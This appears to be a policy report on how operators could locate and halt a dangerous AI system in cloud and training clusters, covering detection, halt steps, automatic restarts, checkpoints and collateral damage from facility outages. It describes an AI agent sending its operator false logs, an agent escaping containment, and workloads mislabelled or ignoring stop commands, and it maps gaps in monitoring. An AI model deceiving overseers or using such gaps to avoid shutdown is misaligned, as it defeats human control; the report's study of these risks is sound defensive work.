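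Searching a smaller group of machines reduces false alarms. If billing records show that the suspected tenant rents 400 nodes, and 200 of those run the target system, the same classifier makes far fewer mistakes. False alarms hardly matter on a training campus where nearly every node is part of the same run.

| Nodes searched | Running the target | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
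| All 10,000 in a mixed facility | 200 | 190 | 490 | 10 |
| 400 rented by the suspected tenant | 200 | 190 | 10 | 10 |
| All 10,000 on a training campus | 9,500 | 9,025 | 25 | 475 |

A classifier is therefore most useful as a check on records. It could show that a node labelled as idle is running AI, or that a tenant has left machines off its declared list. An operator who used only a classifier to search a cloud region should check the results further before acting on them.

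### What stays out of sight

Some of the gaps exist for good reason, because customers pay cloud providers partly to keep their data and methods private. Jiang and colleagues could not test their system on outside tenants' large jobs because of those tenants' privacy. Ansari argues that monitoring conflicts more sharply with privacy for inference, since monitoring individual requests means monitoring what people ask. Methods that measure power or traffic don't read anyone's text. They also still work when traffic is encrypted, because encryption hides a message's contents from the network but not its timing, size or destination.

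Confidential computing protects a program's memory while it runs, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. A provider might then know that a tenant was using eight GPUs heavily but be unable to check which model was on them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a more helpful use of the same technology on Nvidia GPUs, using protected hardware to check that a model's code and weights match an agreed version. The tenant would have to consent to this beforehand.

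If a company rents GPUs from a cloud provider and re-rents them to its own customers, the provider's records show the reseller, and only the reseller knows who is using a given node. Each provider's records also cover only its own machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need a shared platform to total a customer's computing across several providers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud records do not cover machines on a company's own premises.

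The usefulness of these methods depends on whom the investigator can trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs provide little trustworthy data about their own use, a serious weakness if the chips' owner is hiding something. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 already had a commercial basis but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Trust may be less of a problem in an emergency halt, because a cooperative cloud provider controls the system software beneath its tenants' programs, so a tenant cannot readily falsify the chip measurements the provider reads. That advantage disappears if the AI has compromised the provider's systems. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent sends its operator false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. An independent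 power meter might reveal the discrepancy if someone had installed it before the emergency.

Privately held copies are the hardest to find. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so well that they never leave a particular datacenter, and watching that datacenter closely. This could work for a closed model that its developer serves from a few sites. A developer that licenses its weights to other firms would need each firm to keep a list of the machines it runs the model on. If anyone can download the model, no one would have a complete list.

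## What happens when an operator halts only some machines?

An operator with an accurate list of the machines running a dangerous AI system may still halt too little or too much. The software that manages large clusters automatically replaces failed machines, and it replaces halted ones too, so the AI system may keep running elsewhere in the cluster. The halt may also disrupt other customers who use some of the same equipment and services.

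A full halt has six steps: block new work, revoke the AI's credentials, stop its jobs, isolate its nodes from the network, cut their power, and confirm that it has stopped. Some halts need fewer steps. For example, a training run that ends when the operator cancels it does not need a power cut.

### The six steps

Blocking new work keeps the scheduler from starting more copies of the AI while the operator deals with the existing ones. Many training clusters use Slurm, a free scheduler that runs on most of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, explains that an administrator can set a partition (a named group of nodes) to "DOWN", which stops Slurm from starting jobs there but lets running jobs continue. If several tenants share the partition, none of them can start new work there, so holding only the suspect user's jobs would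 be less disruptive.

For a deployed model, the operator also has to block requests from everyone or from particular accounts. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that filtering network addresses or restricting access to the model could stop a malicious customer, but that stopping an agent that has escaped containment may require several broader measures at once.

An AI agent that still has a valid key to a cloud account could rent new machines after the operator has stopped the old ones. Changing a password does not always end a session that is already open, and some login tokens work until they expire, so the operator may have to end sessions separately. If the AI uses the same account as a company's other software, revoking that account's keys stops both. The operator also has to keep its own access for the remaining steps.

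An operator can usually stop a job on all its nodes with one scheduler command. Many deployed models run under Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and manages copies of a program, called replicas, across a cluster. When an operator reduces the number of replicas, Kubernetes gives each surplus one a grace period to shut down cleanly, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Manual Scaling for a Deployment*. The grace period is useful in routine maintenance, but in an emergency the operator might prefer to end the programs at once.

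Network isolation deals with programs that keep running anyway. It can be as narrow as blocking one address. To stop a training job, it also has to cut the links between the job's own nodes. The operator needs a separate management connection to the isolated nodes to send them further commands.

Cutting a node's power stops anything still running on it. Most datacenter servers contain a small management computer that can switch the main machine off remotely, so the operator can usually do this without touching the building's electrical circuits. Losing power erases the node's working memory, including evidence that investigators might want, but not its drives. The operator should also check whether the node will return to service if it restarts. By default, the job scheduler Slurm keeps a failed node out of service until an administrator restores it, but its developer, SchedMD, describes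 settings that return the node to service automatically.

An error in response to a test question isn't enough to confirm that a model has halted. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 74 percent of them produced a generic server error, even though nobody had tried to shut the models down. Better evidence would be a drop in the nodes' power use to idle levels, an end to their network traffic, and a scheduler record with no copies running or waiting in any region. The operator also has to keep monitoring for longer than an automatic recovery takes.

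### Why stopped work starts again

In Kubernetes, an engineer describes a workload's desired state in advance, such as 40 replicas of a model. Kubernetes' *Deployments* describes a controller that keeps changing the cluster's actual state to match. If a replica fails, Kubernetes replaces it and sends traffic only to healthy replicas. If a node becomes unavailable, Kubernetes moves its work to other nodes.

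An operator who kills ten of the 40 replicas will therefore soon have 40 again if suitable nodes are free. To stop the model, the operator has to set the desired number to zero. This removes every replica but keeps the description, so anyone with the right permissions can restart the model by entering a positive number. Deleting the description too would make an accidental restart less likely.

Many services also use an autoscaler, which changes the number of replicas to match demand. It overrides manual changes, so if an operator reduces 40 replicas to 10, the number may climb back. But setting the number to zero by hand has always paused the autoscaler (Kubernetes, 2026).

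In Kubernetes 1.37, the latest version, an autoscaler can reduce a workload to zero replicas by itself when there is nothing to do, then start it again when tasks arrive. An operator who finds a model with no replicas therefore cannot assume that it will stay off. Kubernetes records whether the autoscaler scaled the model to zero, and the operator should check that record. Otherwise, a few tasks left in a queue could restart the model hours later.

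The order of the steps matters for the same reason. If the operator isolates a node before changing the desired state, the scheduler loses contact with it and starts a replacement elsewhere. The original copy may still be running on the isolated node, in which case there are two copies.

Training jobs can restart in a similar way. When Slurm loses contact with a node, it normally kills any job using that node, including the parts on other nodes. SchedMD notes that a failed batch job, one that runs unattended from a script, typically returns to the queue and runs again. AWS's *Scenario 2* describes an option that prevents this, but the user chooses it when submitting the job. An operator halting someone else's job should cancel the job rather than just disable its nodes.

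Cloud services may add their own recovery systems. AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume* describes one that automatically replaces faulty nodes and restarts training from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The system in Nvidia's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide* restarts failed jobs immediately and changes their settings to avoid the problematic nodes. It also has a watchdog to prevent long interruptions if the recovery does not go as planned. The operator would have to turn off such systems for the targeted job before halting its nodes.

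Deployed models already recover quickly. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 replica restarts over 18 weeks, or about 46 a day, in an Nvidia cluster of 918 GPUs. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes.

The new design recovers much faster. It keeps a standby copy of the serving program ready on the same GPUs, and a separate process holds the model's weights in GPU memory so they stay there if the first copy crashes. In tests on four models, the standby took over in less than seven seconds. An operator who killed only the active serving program on such a node would barely interrupt the model. To stop it, the operator would also have to end the standby and the process that holds the weights, or else turn off the node.

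### Halting some copies of a deployed model

Even if nothing restarts the halted replicas, the others can take over their work. Suppose a model has 1,000 replicas, each running at 60 percent of its capacity. Users are then requesting as much work as 600 replicas can do at full capacity. If the operator halts a quarter of the replicas, the remaining 750 have to do the same work, and the load on each rises to 600 ÷ 750, or 80 percent. More generally:

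*Load after the halt = load before the halt ÷ (1 − fraction of replicas halted)*

The remaining replicas reach full capacity only when the operator has halted 40 percent of all replicas. If the operator halts more, some requests go unanswered, but the model is still running.

| Replicas halted | Replicas left | Load on each | Requests the model can still answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60% | All |
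| 250 | 750 | 80% | All |
| 400 | 600 | 100% | All, with no capacity to spare |
| 700 | 300 | 100% | Half |
| 990 | 10 | 100% | Fewer than 2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | None | None |

Halting 990 of a model's 1,000 replicas would be a severe outage for the public, yet a dangerous agent might need only one of the remaining ten to keep running. Blocking the account is a better way to stop one customer's agent, but if the model itself is the problem, the operator has to stop every replica.

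The 60 percent load is only an illustration, but Saereesitthipitak and colleagues report that operators routinely pay for more GPUs than they need so that healthy replicas can take over while a failed one restarts. A real service would probably slow down before it reached 100 percent load, because requests arrive unevenly. Its load would also rise for a time after the halt, because the surviving machines usually have to redo interrupted requests from the beginning as well as handle the redirected traffic (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026, *LUMEN*).

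Some newer systems avoid much of that repeated work. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes software that continually copies half-finished work to other nodes. If one node fails, another can continue the answer almost immediately. An agent that depended on the halted node might be delayed only briefly.

Traffic can also move to another region. In the Microsoft service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, engineers resolved seven of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic and 14 by restarting nodes or moving work to healthy ones. Spare GPU capacity was the main limit on moving work. Engineers resolved only one incident by deleting a deployment, the action closest to a deliberate halt. The staff therefore had much more practice keeping models running than stopping them.

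To stop a model that it serves from several regions, a company would have to set the desired number of replicas to zero in each region and on every other cloud that offers the model. If it missed a region with enough spare capacity, users might hardly notice the attempt.

### Halting part of a training run

Training runs are more fragile. In a synchronous run, the nodes work in step, so a single missing node halts the whole run until a replacement arrives and the run restarts from a checkpoint.

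Suppose a synchronous run needs 2,048 nodes and has 32 spares. If the operator halts up to 32 nodes, the run pauses, brings in spares and continues at full size. If the operator halts 33, only 2,047 nodes are left, and the run stalls until the scheduler finds another node, unless its software can continue with fewer nodes.

A training run can continue on fewer nodes if it consists of groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. With 16 groups of 128 nodes, the 2,047 remaining nodes are enough for 15 complete groups, so training could continue at about 94 percent of its original speed. Halting 1,024 nodes would leave 1,056, counting the spares, which is enough for eight groups running at half the original overall speed.

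*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built in which groups of thousands of GPUs exchange results at the end of each training step. If a GPU fails, only its group goes offline and the others continue. Meta keeps each group within one datacenter building and places different groups in different buildings. Shutting down one building on such a campus might therefore slow the training run without ending it.

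*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, estimates how many machines are likely to fail together and keeps enough spares for 99 percent of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that is four spares. If more than four machines fail, the system asks the scheduler for the rest. An operator trying to stop the job could exhaust the spares quickly, but would also have to stop the scheduler from supplying more machines.

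Published figures for large runs show how often such systems recover from failures. *MoFa* (2025) quotes the Llama 3 figure, which comes from 2024 and is mainly of historical interest. Productive time is the share of a run's total time spent making progress.

| Training run | GPUs | Interruptions | Recovery and productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 405B (2024, history) | 16,384 | 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or one every three hours | Not given in *MoFa* |
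| ByteDance production run (2025) | 9,600 | Not given as a single rate | Up to 97% productive over three months |
| Meta's recurring training job (2026) | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% productive |
| Meta, fully synchronous (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | Up to 10 minutes per failure; 44% productive |
| Meta, with groups that can drop out (2026) | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes (estimate) | 3 minutes per failure; 80% productive |

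A run that fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to recover makes progress for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent of the time.

These were accidental failures, usually of a single machine, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if an operator deliberately halted hundreds of nodes. They do suggest that losing a few nodes would be an ordinary event for a large run, and that the run would often resume before anyone intervened. The recovery pause is a good time to cancel the job. At Meta, re-establishing the connections among 98,000 GPUs alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000.

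### What a checkpoint preserves

Cancelling a training job does not destroy the model. Wan and colleagues note that checkpoints are often 30 minutes or 100 training steps apart and held in remote storage. A sudden halt might waste half an hour of work on thousands of GPUs. That is expensive, but the loss is modest compared with the benefit of stopping a run that may be dangerous, and the developer can resume from the checkpoint if the alarm proves false.

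ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 1 percent. It keeps copies in the training machines' own memory and drives. Each machine also sends a backup to a machine in a different group, so the run can recover even if an entire group is lost. In Meta's design, a restarting group can fetch the latest checkpoint directly from GPUs in other groups.

The same precautions make it harder to put a dangerous model out of use. Because a checkpoint contains the model's weights, the operator would have to prevent access to every copy, including those in remote storage and on the drives of nodes that are switched off. Letting a program save its state before stopping creates one more copy to secure.

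### When a halt affects other customers

The harm a halt does to others depends on what the operator turns off. Large AI jobs usually have whole nodes to themselves, as in Alibaba's clusters, so stopping one of their nodes rarely affects another customer directly. Smaller jobs may share a node. The scheduler Slurm, for example, can assign whole nodes to a job or divide one node's processors among several jobs. When a shared node goes down, all the jobs on it normally stop.

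Inference services share whole clusters. The Nvidia cluster ran about 150 replicas of various language and image models. Microsoft's models run on GPU clusters managed by Kubernetes. Shutting down one of these clusters to stop one model would also interrupt the other models running on it.

Stopping a single endpoint, the address at which programs reach a particular model, would be far more precise. Ranganathan and colleagues found that 150 of the 156 incidents they studied affected only one endpoint, which suggests that a provider could stop one model without disturbing most of its others. But these incidents were accidental faults rather than deliberate halts, and the study did not examine customers who used the same cloud for something other than AI.

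A network switch connects many machines, and ByteDance assumes in its planning that one failed switch can remove 32 of them from a job. Those machines may all belong to the same run on a dedicated training campus, but in a cloud region or colocation facility, the switch could also carry a bank's or hospital's traffic.

Training jobs often share remote storage too. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded 1,104 incidents in which training jobs had trouble with HDFS, a distributed file system. Shutting down a storage system to protect one run's checkpoints would probably interrupt every other job that used it. Identity services are likely to have even more users, as Google's authorisation failure of June 2025 illustrates.

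In each case, the operator can usually take a narrower action:

| Component | Who commonly shares it with an AI workload | A narrower way to halt the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Host server | For large jobs, usually nobody; for smaller jobs, mostly other AI work | Stop the job or virtual machine |
| Network switch | Other AI jobs on a training campus; potentially any tenant in a cloud region | Block the node's port or address |
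| Storage system | The company's other jobs; in a cloud, often other tenants | Remove one account's access |
| Identity service | Most services of the company or cloud region | Revoke the AI's credentials |

Halting fewer machines takes more time and information, so an operator in a hurry may accept some unnecessary damage. When ByteDance repairs a training run and cannot quickly tell which machine is at fault, it removes a group of about eight, even though usually only one or two are faulty. Leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a longer search would waste more computing time. The healthy machines in the group belong to the same job, so removing them does not affect other customers. In a mixed facility, removing a whole group could take a hospital's server offline.

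### The Phoenix trial

The electricity industry has produced some of the best evidence that an operator can control selected AI jobs without disturbing the rest. Emerald AI, which develops software to adjust datacenters' power use, ran a trial in an Oracle cloud region in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 32 nodes. Most of these researchers work for Emerald AI.

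They labelled every job according to how much it could slow down, on average, over three to six hours:

| Class | Largest permitted slowdown | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference that could not tolerate delay |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Some inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Some inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, and some fine-tuning and inference |

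The software could limit the power of individual GPUs, pause jobs or give them fewer GPUs. It chose among these measures using predictions of how each job would respond, and it did not apply any of them to Flex 0 jobs. In one of the four job mixes, 26 nodes ran training or fine-tuning that could slow down, while the other six ran Flex 0 inference.

On 1 and 3 May 2025, when demand on the local grid was high, the software cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours. It lowered and restored power gradually, over 15 minutes each time. In another test, based on a 2020 grid emergency in California, it cut power use by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its permitted slowdown.

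The trial is good evidence that, when each job is labeled accurately, one program can slow or pause some AI jobs while others in the same cluster run at full speed. An operator could use similar labels and commands to carry out a selective halt, at least as far as stopping the jobs.

However, everyone in the trial cooperated. The researchers chose the jobs, agreed on the labels with industry partners and measured each job's behaviour beforehand. Training jobs saved a checkpoint and stopped on request. In an emergency, a tenant might have labelled a dangerous workload as Flex 0, so the software would leave it running, or the AI might have gained enough control of its node to ignore the command to stop.

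The software's task was also easier than halting a workload. It had to cut the cluster's total power by a quarter, which it could do by slowing many jobs slightly, whereas a halt requires shutting one workload down completely, keeping it from restarting and securing its checkpoints. The researchers measured the test jobs rather than the effects on Oracle's other customers, and they used only one cluster. To halt a model that runs in several cloud regions, an operator would need accurate labels and a reliable stop command in all of them.

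## What else stops when a facility or a widely used AI model is switched off?

An operator who cannot stop one AI workload on its own may have to shut down the whole facility. No government appears to have shut down a facility that also hosts other services to stop an AI system. But war, fire and cooling failures have shut down whole facilities, and cloud services have failed without damage to any building. These outages are imperfect evidence of which services a deliberate shutdown would interrupt and how long they would take to return, but they are the best available.

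### The Gulf: two of three zones at once

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting. EnterpriseAM reported that the power cut at the UAE site extended to its backup generators.

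Amazon's UAE region has three availability zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two, which defeated standard backup plans. Suppose a bank's payment system runs in all three zones at 60 percent of capacity. If one zone fails, the other two can do its work by running at 90 percent. If two fail, the last zone would have to run at 180 percent. To survive that, the bank would have to keep every zone at or below a third of its capacity, which means paying for at least three times as many machines as it normally needs.

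About 60 Amazon cloud services were down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and the investment firm Sarwa had trouble with their contact centres and other services, and that the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay and the ride-hailing company Careem had outages.

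Careem was fully operational again by Tuesday, 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. Amazon expected its own recovery to take much longer because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Amazon urged customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions. The conflict disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and Amazon helped customers move to servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*. A company can therefore recover well before its datacenter does, but only if it can run its systems elsewhere and has a recent copy of its data there.

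Shutting down one zone probably wouldn't stop a chatbot, because replicas in the other zones would take over. Many cloud customers have also planned for the loss of a single zone. Shutting down every zone in the region would stop more replicas, but it would also defeat the backup plans of any bank or hospital that relied on a second zone there. A training run on its own campus may be easier to isolate, because one site may contain the entire run and few outside services.

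### South Korea: most systems went off on purpose

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a backup-battery room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a datacenter that runs much of the South Korean government's computing. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the fire disabled hundreds of services. Workers were handling the batteries when the fire started, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025). The fire took down 96 important systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage.

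The first official count after the fire was 647 systems offline. Of these, 551 had escaped direct damage, so about 85 percent were off mainly because someone had decided to turn them off. This makes the fire the closest of these cases to a deliberate facility shutdown, although staff had to restart the machines in a building that had just burned.

The data centre fire in South Korea disrupted services well beyond government offices. Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (2025) lists Korea Post, the public-services portal Government24 and the mobile identity app among the services people could no longer reach. Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) reports that the customs, police and fire agencies were also affected, and that some people could not use their mobile ID for internet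 banking. These customers had trouble identifying themselves even though the private banks had lost no machines.

Staff restarted the site in a fixed order. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reported that by 7 a.m. on 28 September they had restarted more than half of the network equipment and 763 of 767 core security devices. They planned to restart the 551 undamaged systems next, in sequence, checking that each one worked. The safety minister gave the first figure below on 29 September. The others come from the same newspaper's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored* and *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*.

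| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share of the final count of 709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 46 | 6% |
| 9 October | 13 | About 193 | 27% |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 | 50% |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 | 68% |

Even if all 193 systems running on 9 October were undamaged ones, more than 350 other undamaged systems were still down almost two weeks after the fire. Some of them presumably relied on equipment that had burned. Officials also took nearly two weeks to establish that 709 systems had stopped, rather than 647. An authority that shut down a mixed facility in an emergency might also lack a complete list of what it had turned off.

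Ranking the systems by importance seems to have helped. By 24 October, staff had restored 34 of the 40 systems in the top grade (85 percent), compared with 62 percent of those in the lowest. The other six top-grade systems had by then been down for four weeks. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that the fire had exposed major gaps in the government's backups. President Lee Jae Myung later called for a second backup system.

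### Northern Virginia: no building lost

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began when the software fault described earlier erased the network addresses of a database called DynamoDB. The fault was in a system that Amazon had built to be resilient. One program regularly drew up a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program, each in its own zone, put the plans into effect. According to AWS, one copy fell far behind and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old plans at the same moment and deleted that one just after it went live, which left the database with no addresses.

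Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, so more than 80 percent of it came after they had fixed the original fault.

Amazon's management software first had to renew its links with all the physical servers in the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which slowed down the rest. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited new work and restarted some of the management machines to clear the queues, and the software had renewed every link by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without proper connections until 10:36 a.m.

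Automatic failover made matters worse. Amazon's load balancers test machines regularly and stop using any that fail. New machines were going into service before their network settings arrived, so some failed the test even though nothing was wrong with them. The system then removed working capacity, and engineers had to turn off automatic failover to restore it.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage affected the workplace-messaging service Slack, the software company Atlassian and the social app Snapchat, among others, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Three days after the outage, Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority announced in *Digital Government Services are now operating normally* (2025) that it had resolved problems in a few government systems, which it blamed on a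 "global cloud infrastructure disruption". It did not name Amazon, but the timing is consistent with the AWS outage.

The outage also affected regions where nothing had failed. Some customers could not sign in to manage their machines in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's data-analysis service Redshift in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift was checking their group membership through an interface in Northern Virginia. Some Redshift systems in Virginia were not available again until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

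Disabling a common service like this one to stop an AI system might cause more disruption than closing a building. Customers in distant regions would lose functions they didn't know came from Virginia. Meanwhile, the AI might keep running, as Amazon's existing virtual machines did.

### Why backups help some customers and not others

A backup is most useful when it can run without the site that failed. According to AWS, customers with synchronised copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies during the Virginia outage, although updates between them and Virginia were delayed. Customers who had spread virtual machines across several Virginia zones had less protection, because the zones had separate power and cooling but relied on the same regional software.

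Data can also tie a customer to one place, because spare machines elsewhere are not much use if the only up-to-date copy is in the building that was switched off. Cloud customers are responsible for their own remote backups, as TeleGeography points out, and copying everything to another region costs money. Laws that require banks or hospitals to keep records in the country may rule out the nearest alternative.

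Even a good backup may fail if nobody has practised using it. In October 2025, Amazon's own support site switched to another region as intended, but a subsystem there supplied invalid account information, and the site turned away legitimate customers for almost three hours. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* (2026) observes that many organisations practise for the failure of a single system, but few practise for losing their main site for days.

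Sometimes failover works, but the systems receiving the work don't have enough capacity. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was an extreme example. Its email service, Exchange Online, depends on gateway servers that route users' traffic. A software update in July had introduced a defect that could make these servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect was triggered on 12 November because maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

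Nearly 14 percent of Microsoft's gateway capacity was already out of service, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The remaining servers therefore had to carry about 16 percent more traffic, before counting the extra load from Teams. When a server froze, Microsoft's software redirected its users to healthy ones, which then became more likely to freeze. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. The failure also spread across the regional divisions that should have contained it.

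Microsoft's servers should have handled that load without the defect, so the case is weak evidence that an ordinary shutdown would spread so far. But it illustrates the danger of moving a lot of traffic at once to equipment that has never carried it.

A company may also depend on other companies in the same facility. During Thanksgiving week of 2025, a cooling failure at a colocation facility near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, a large futures exchange, for more than ten hours. Data Center Frontier reports that the failure also disrupted trading firms with computers near the exchange's. Even a firm with a full backup of its own systems in another city could not have traded on CME while the exchange was down.

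### Why restarting takes longer than stopping

An operator can cut a building's power in seconds, but restarting it takes several steps. Staff first check that the building is safe and that the power and cooling work. They then restart the network, followed by security equipment, identity checks, storage and databases, and finally the applications that people use. An application that starts before its database may fail, and someone then has to work out whether it is broken or was started too early.

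A sudden stop may also leave data inconsistent. If a bank's payment system loses power between taking money from one account and adding it to another, the bank has to find and correct the half-finished transfer. Good databases do much of this automatically, but staff may need to check records held in two systems by hand. Data Center Frontier notes that most recovery plans do not cover restoring hundreds of interdependent services from scratch.

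Users make restarting harder by all trying to reconnect at once. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that waiting traffic overwhelmed Microsoft's servers as soon as they came back. The company's automatic recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and the defective update was too old for engineers to reverse in the usual way, so they had to write a new update. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and Microsoft declared it over 12 hours later.

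A deliberate shutdown would add a complication that none of these companies faced, because they wanted everything to come back. An operator who had shut down a mixed facility to stop an AI system would need to restore the hospital's records and the bank's payments but not the AI. Schedulers restart missing workloads by default, so the operator would have to start the control plane in isolation and delete or disable the AI's jobs before giving the control plane any nodes to manage. If the AI might have tampered with the control plane, the operator would also have to check or rebuild it, and every other tenant would have to wait.

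### When the AI model is the critical service

Even if an operator could stop every copy of one AI model without touching any other program, services built on that model would still lose access to it. Halting a training run rarely has this effect, because nobody outside the developer uses an unfinished model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the closest real case. On 12 June 2026, an export-control order required the company to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company disputed how serious this was but disabled both models.

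Disabling the models was much more precise than shutting down a building, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. But it went further than the order, which required only that foreign nationals lose access. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that it took a tool away from people who defend computer networks, while a Chinese competitor, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. Their letter is evidence that security teams had come to rely on Fable 5, but in it they warned of likely harm and did not document attacks that succeeded because the model was unavailable.

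Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, it returned gradually across platforms, with a new filter to block attempts to exploit the model.

Accidental outages of AI models are usually much shorter, but they seem to be common. Claude went offline for thousands of users in early June 2026, a week before the export order. Tairych's *Is AI Your Single Point of Failure?* cites this outage and a survey by the software company Splunk, in which every technology leader reported some AI-related downtime. In that survey, 63 percent said outside suppliers of all kinds often or very often caused them downtime, up from 24 percent in 2024. Tairych was writing for Equinix, which sells the kind of infrastructure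 he recommends. The figures also do not show how serious the interruptions were.

There is less evidence about hospitals. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 disrupted email, Teams and Copilot, its AI assistant. NHS trusts, family doctors, pharmacies and ambulance services in Britain reported problems, and many asked patients not to email them (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*). Earlier that year, NHS England had agreed to give Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff. Those who relied on it may have lost both the assistant and their usual ways of asking colleagues for help that morning.

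ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) describes similar disruption elsewhere. But CNA's *Faxes, phones and Bluetooth* (2026) found that the outage mainly slowed trading and administrative work, and that most organisations said their core systems were still running. The effect of losing Copilot also cannot be separated from that of losing email, which was probably much larger. There appears to be no public record of a hospital that stopped treating patients because a language model was unavailable.

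So far, losing a model seems to slow work down more often than it stops a critical system. This could change quickly as organisations let AI agents carry out whole tasks instead of producing drafts for people to check. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations, or a power company that uses one to dispatch repair crews, needs people who still know how to do those jobs without it. Agents can also depend on other agents. Tairych asks what happens to a business process when one agent in a chain fails, and whether the company would get only part of the result.

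### Planning for the loss of a model

Most of the advice so far comes from companies that sell technology services. Mitchell (2026), in *Kinetic IT warns AI access is a business continuity risk*, reported that the Australian company Kinetic IT saw the Fable 5 order as a reason to treat losing access to a model as a business risk. Its chief transformation officer, Kishore Jayaram, argued that organisations should ask who controls access to a model as well as where it runs. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because American lawmakers have introduced several bills that could lead to one.

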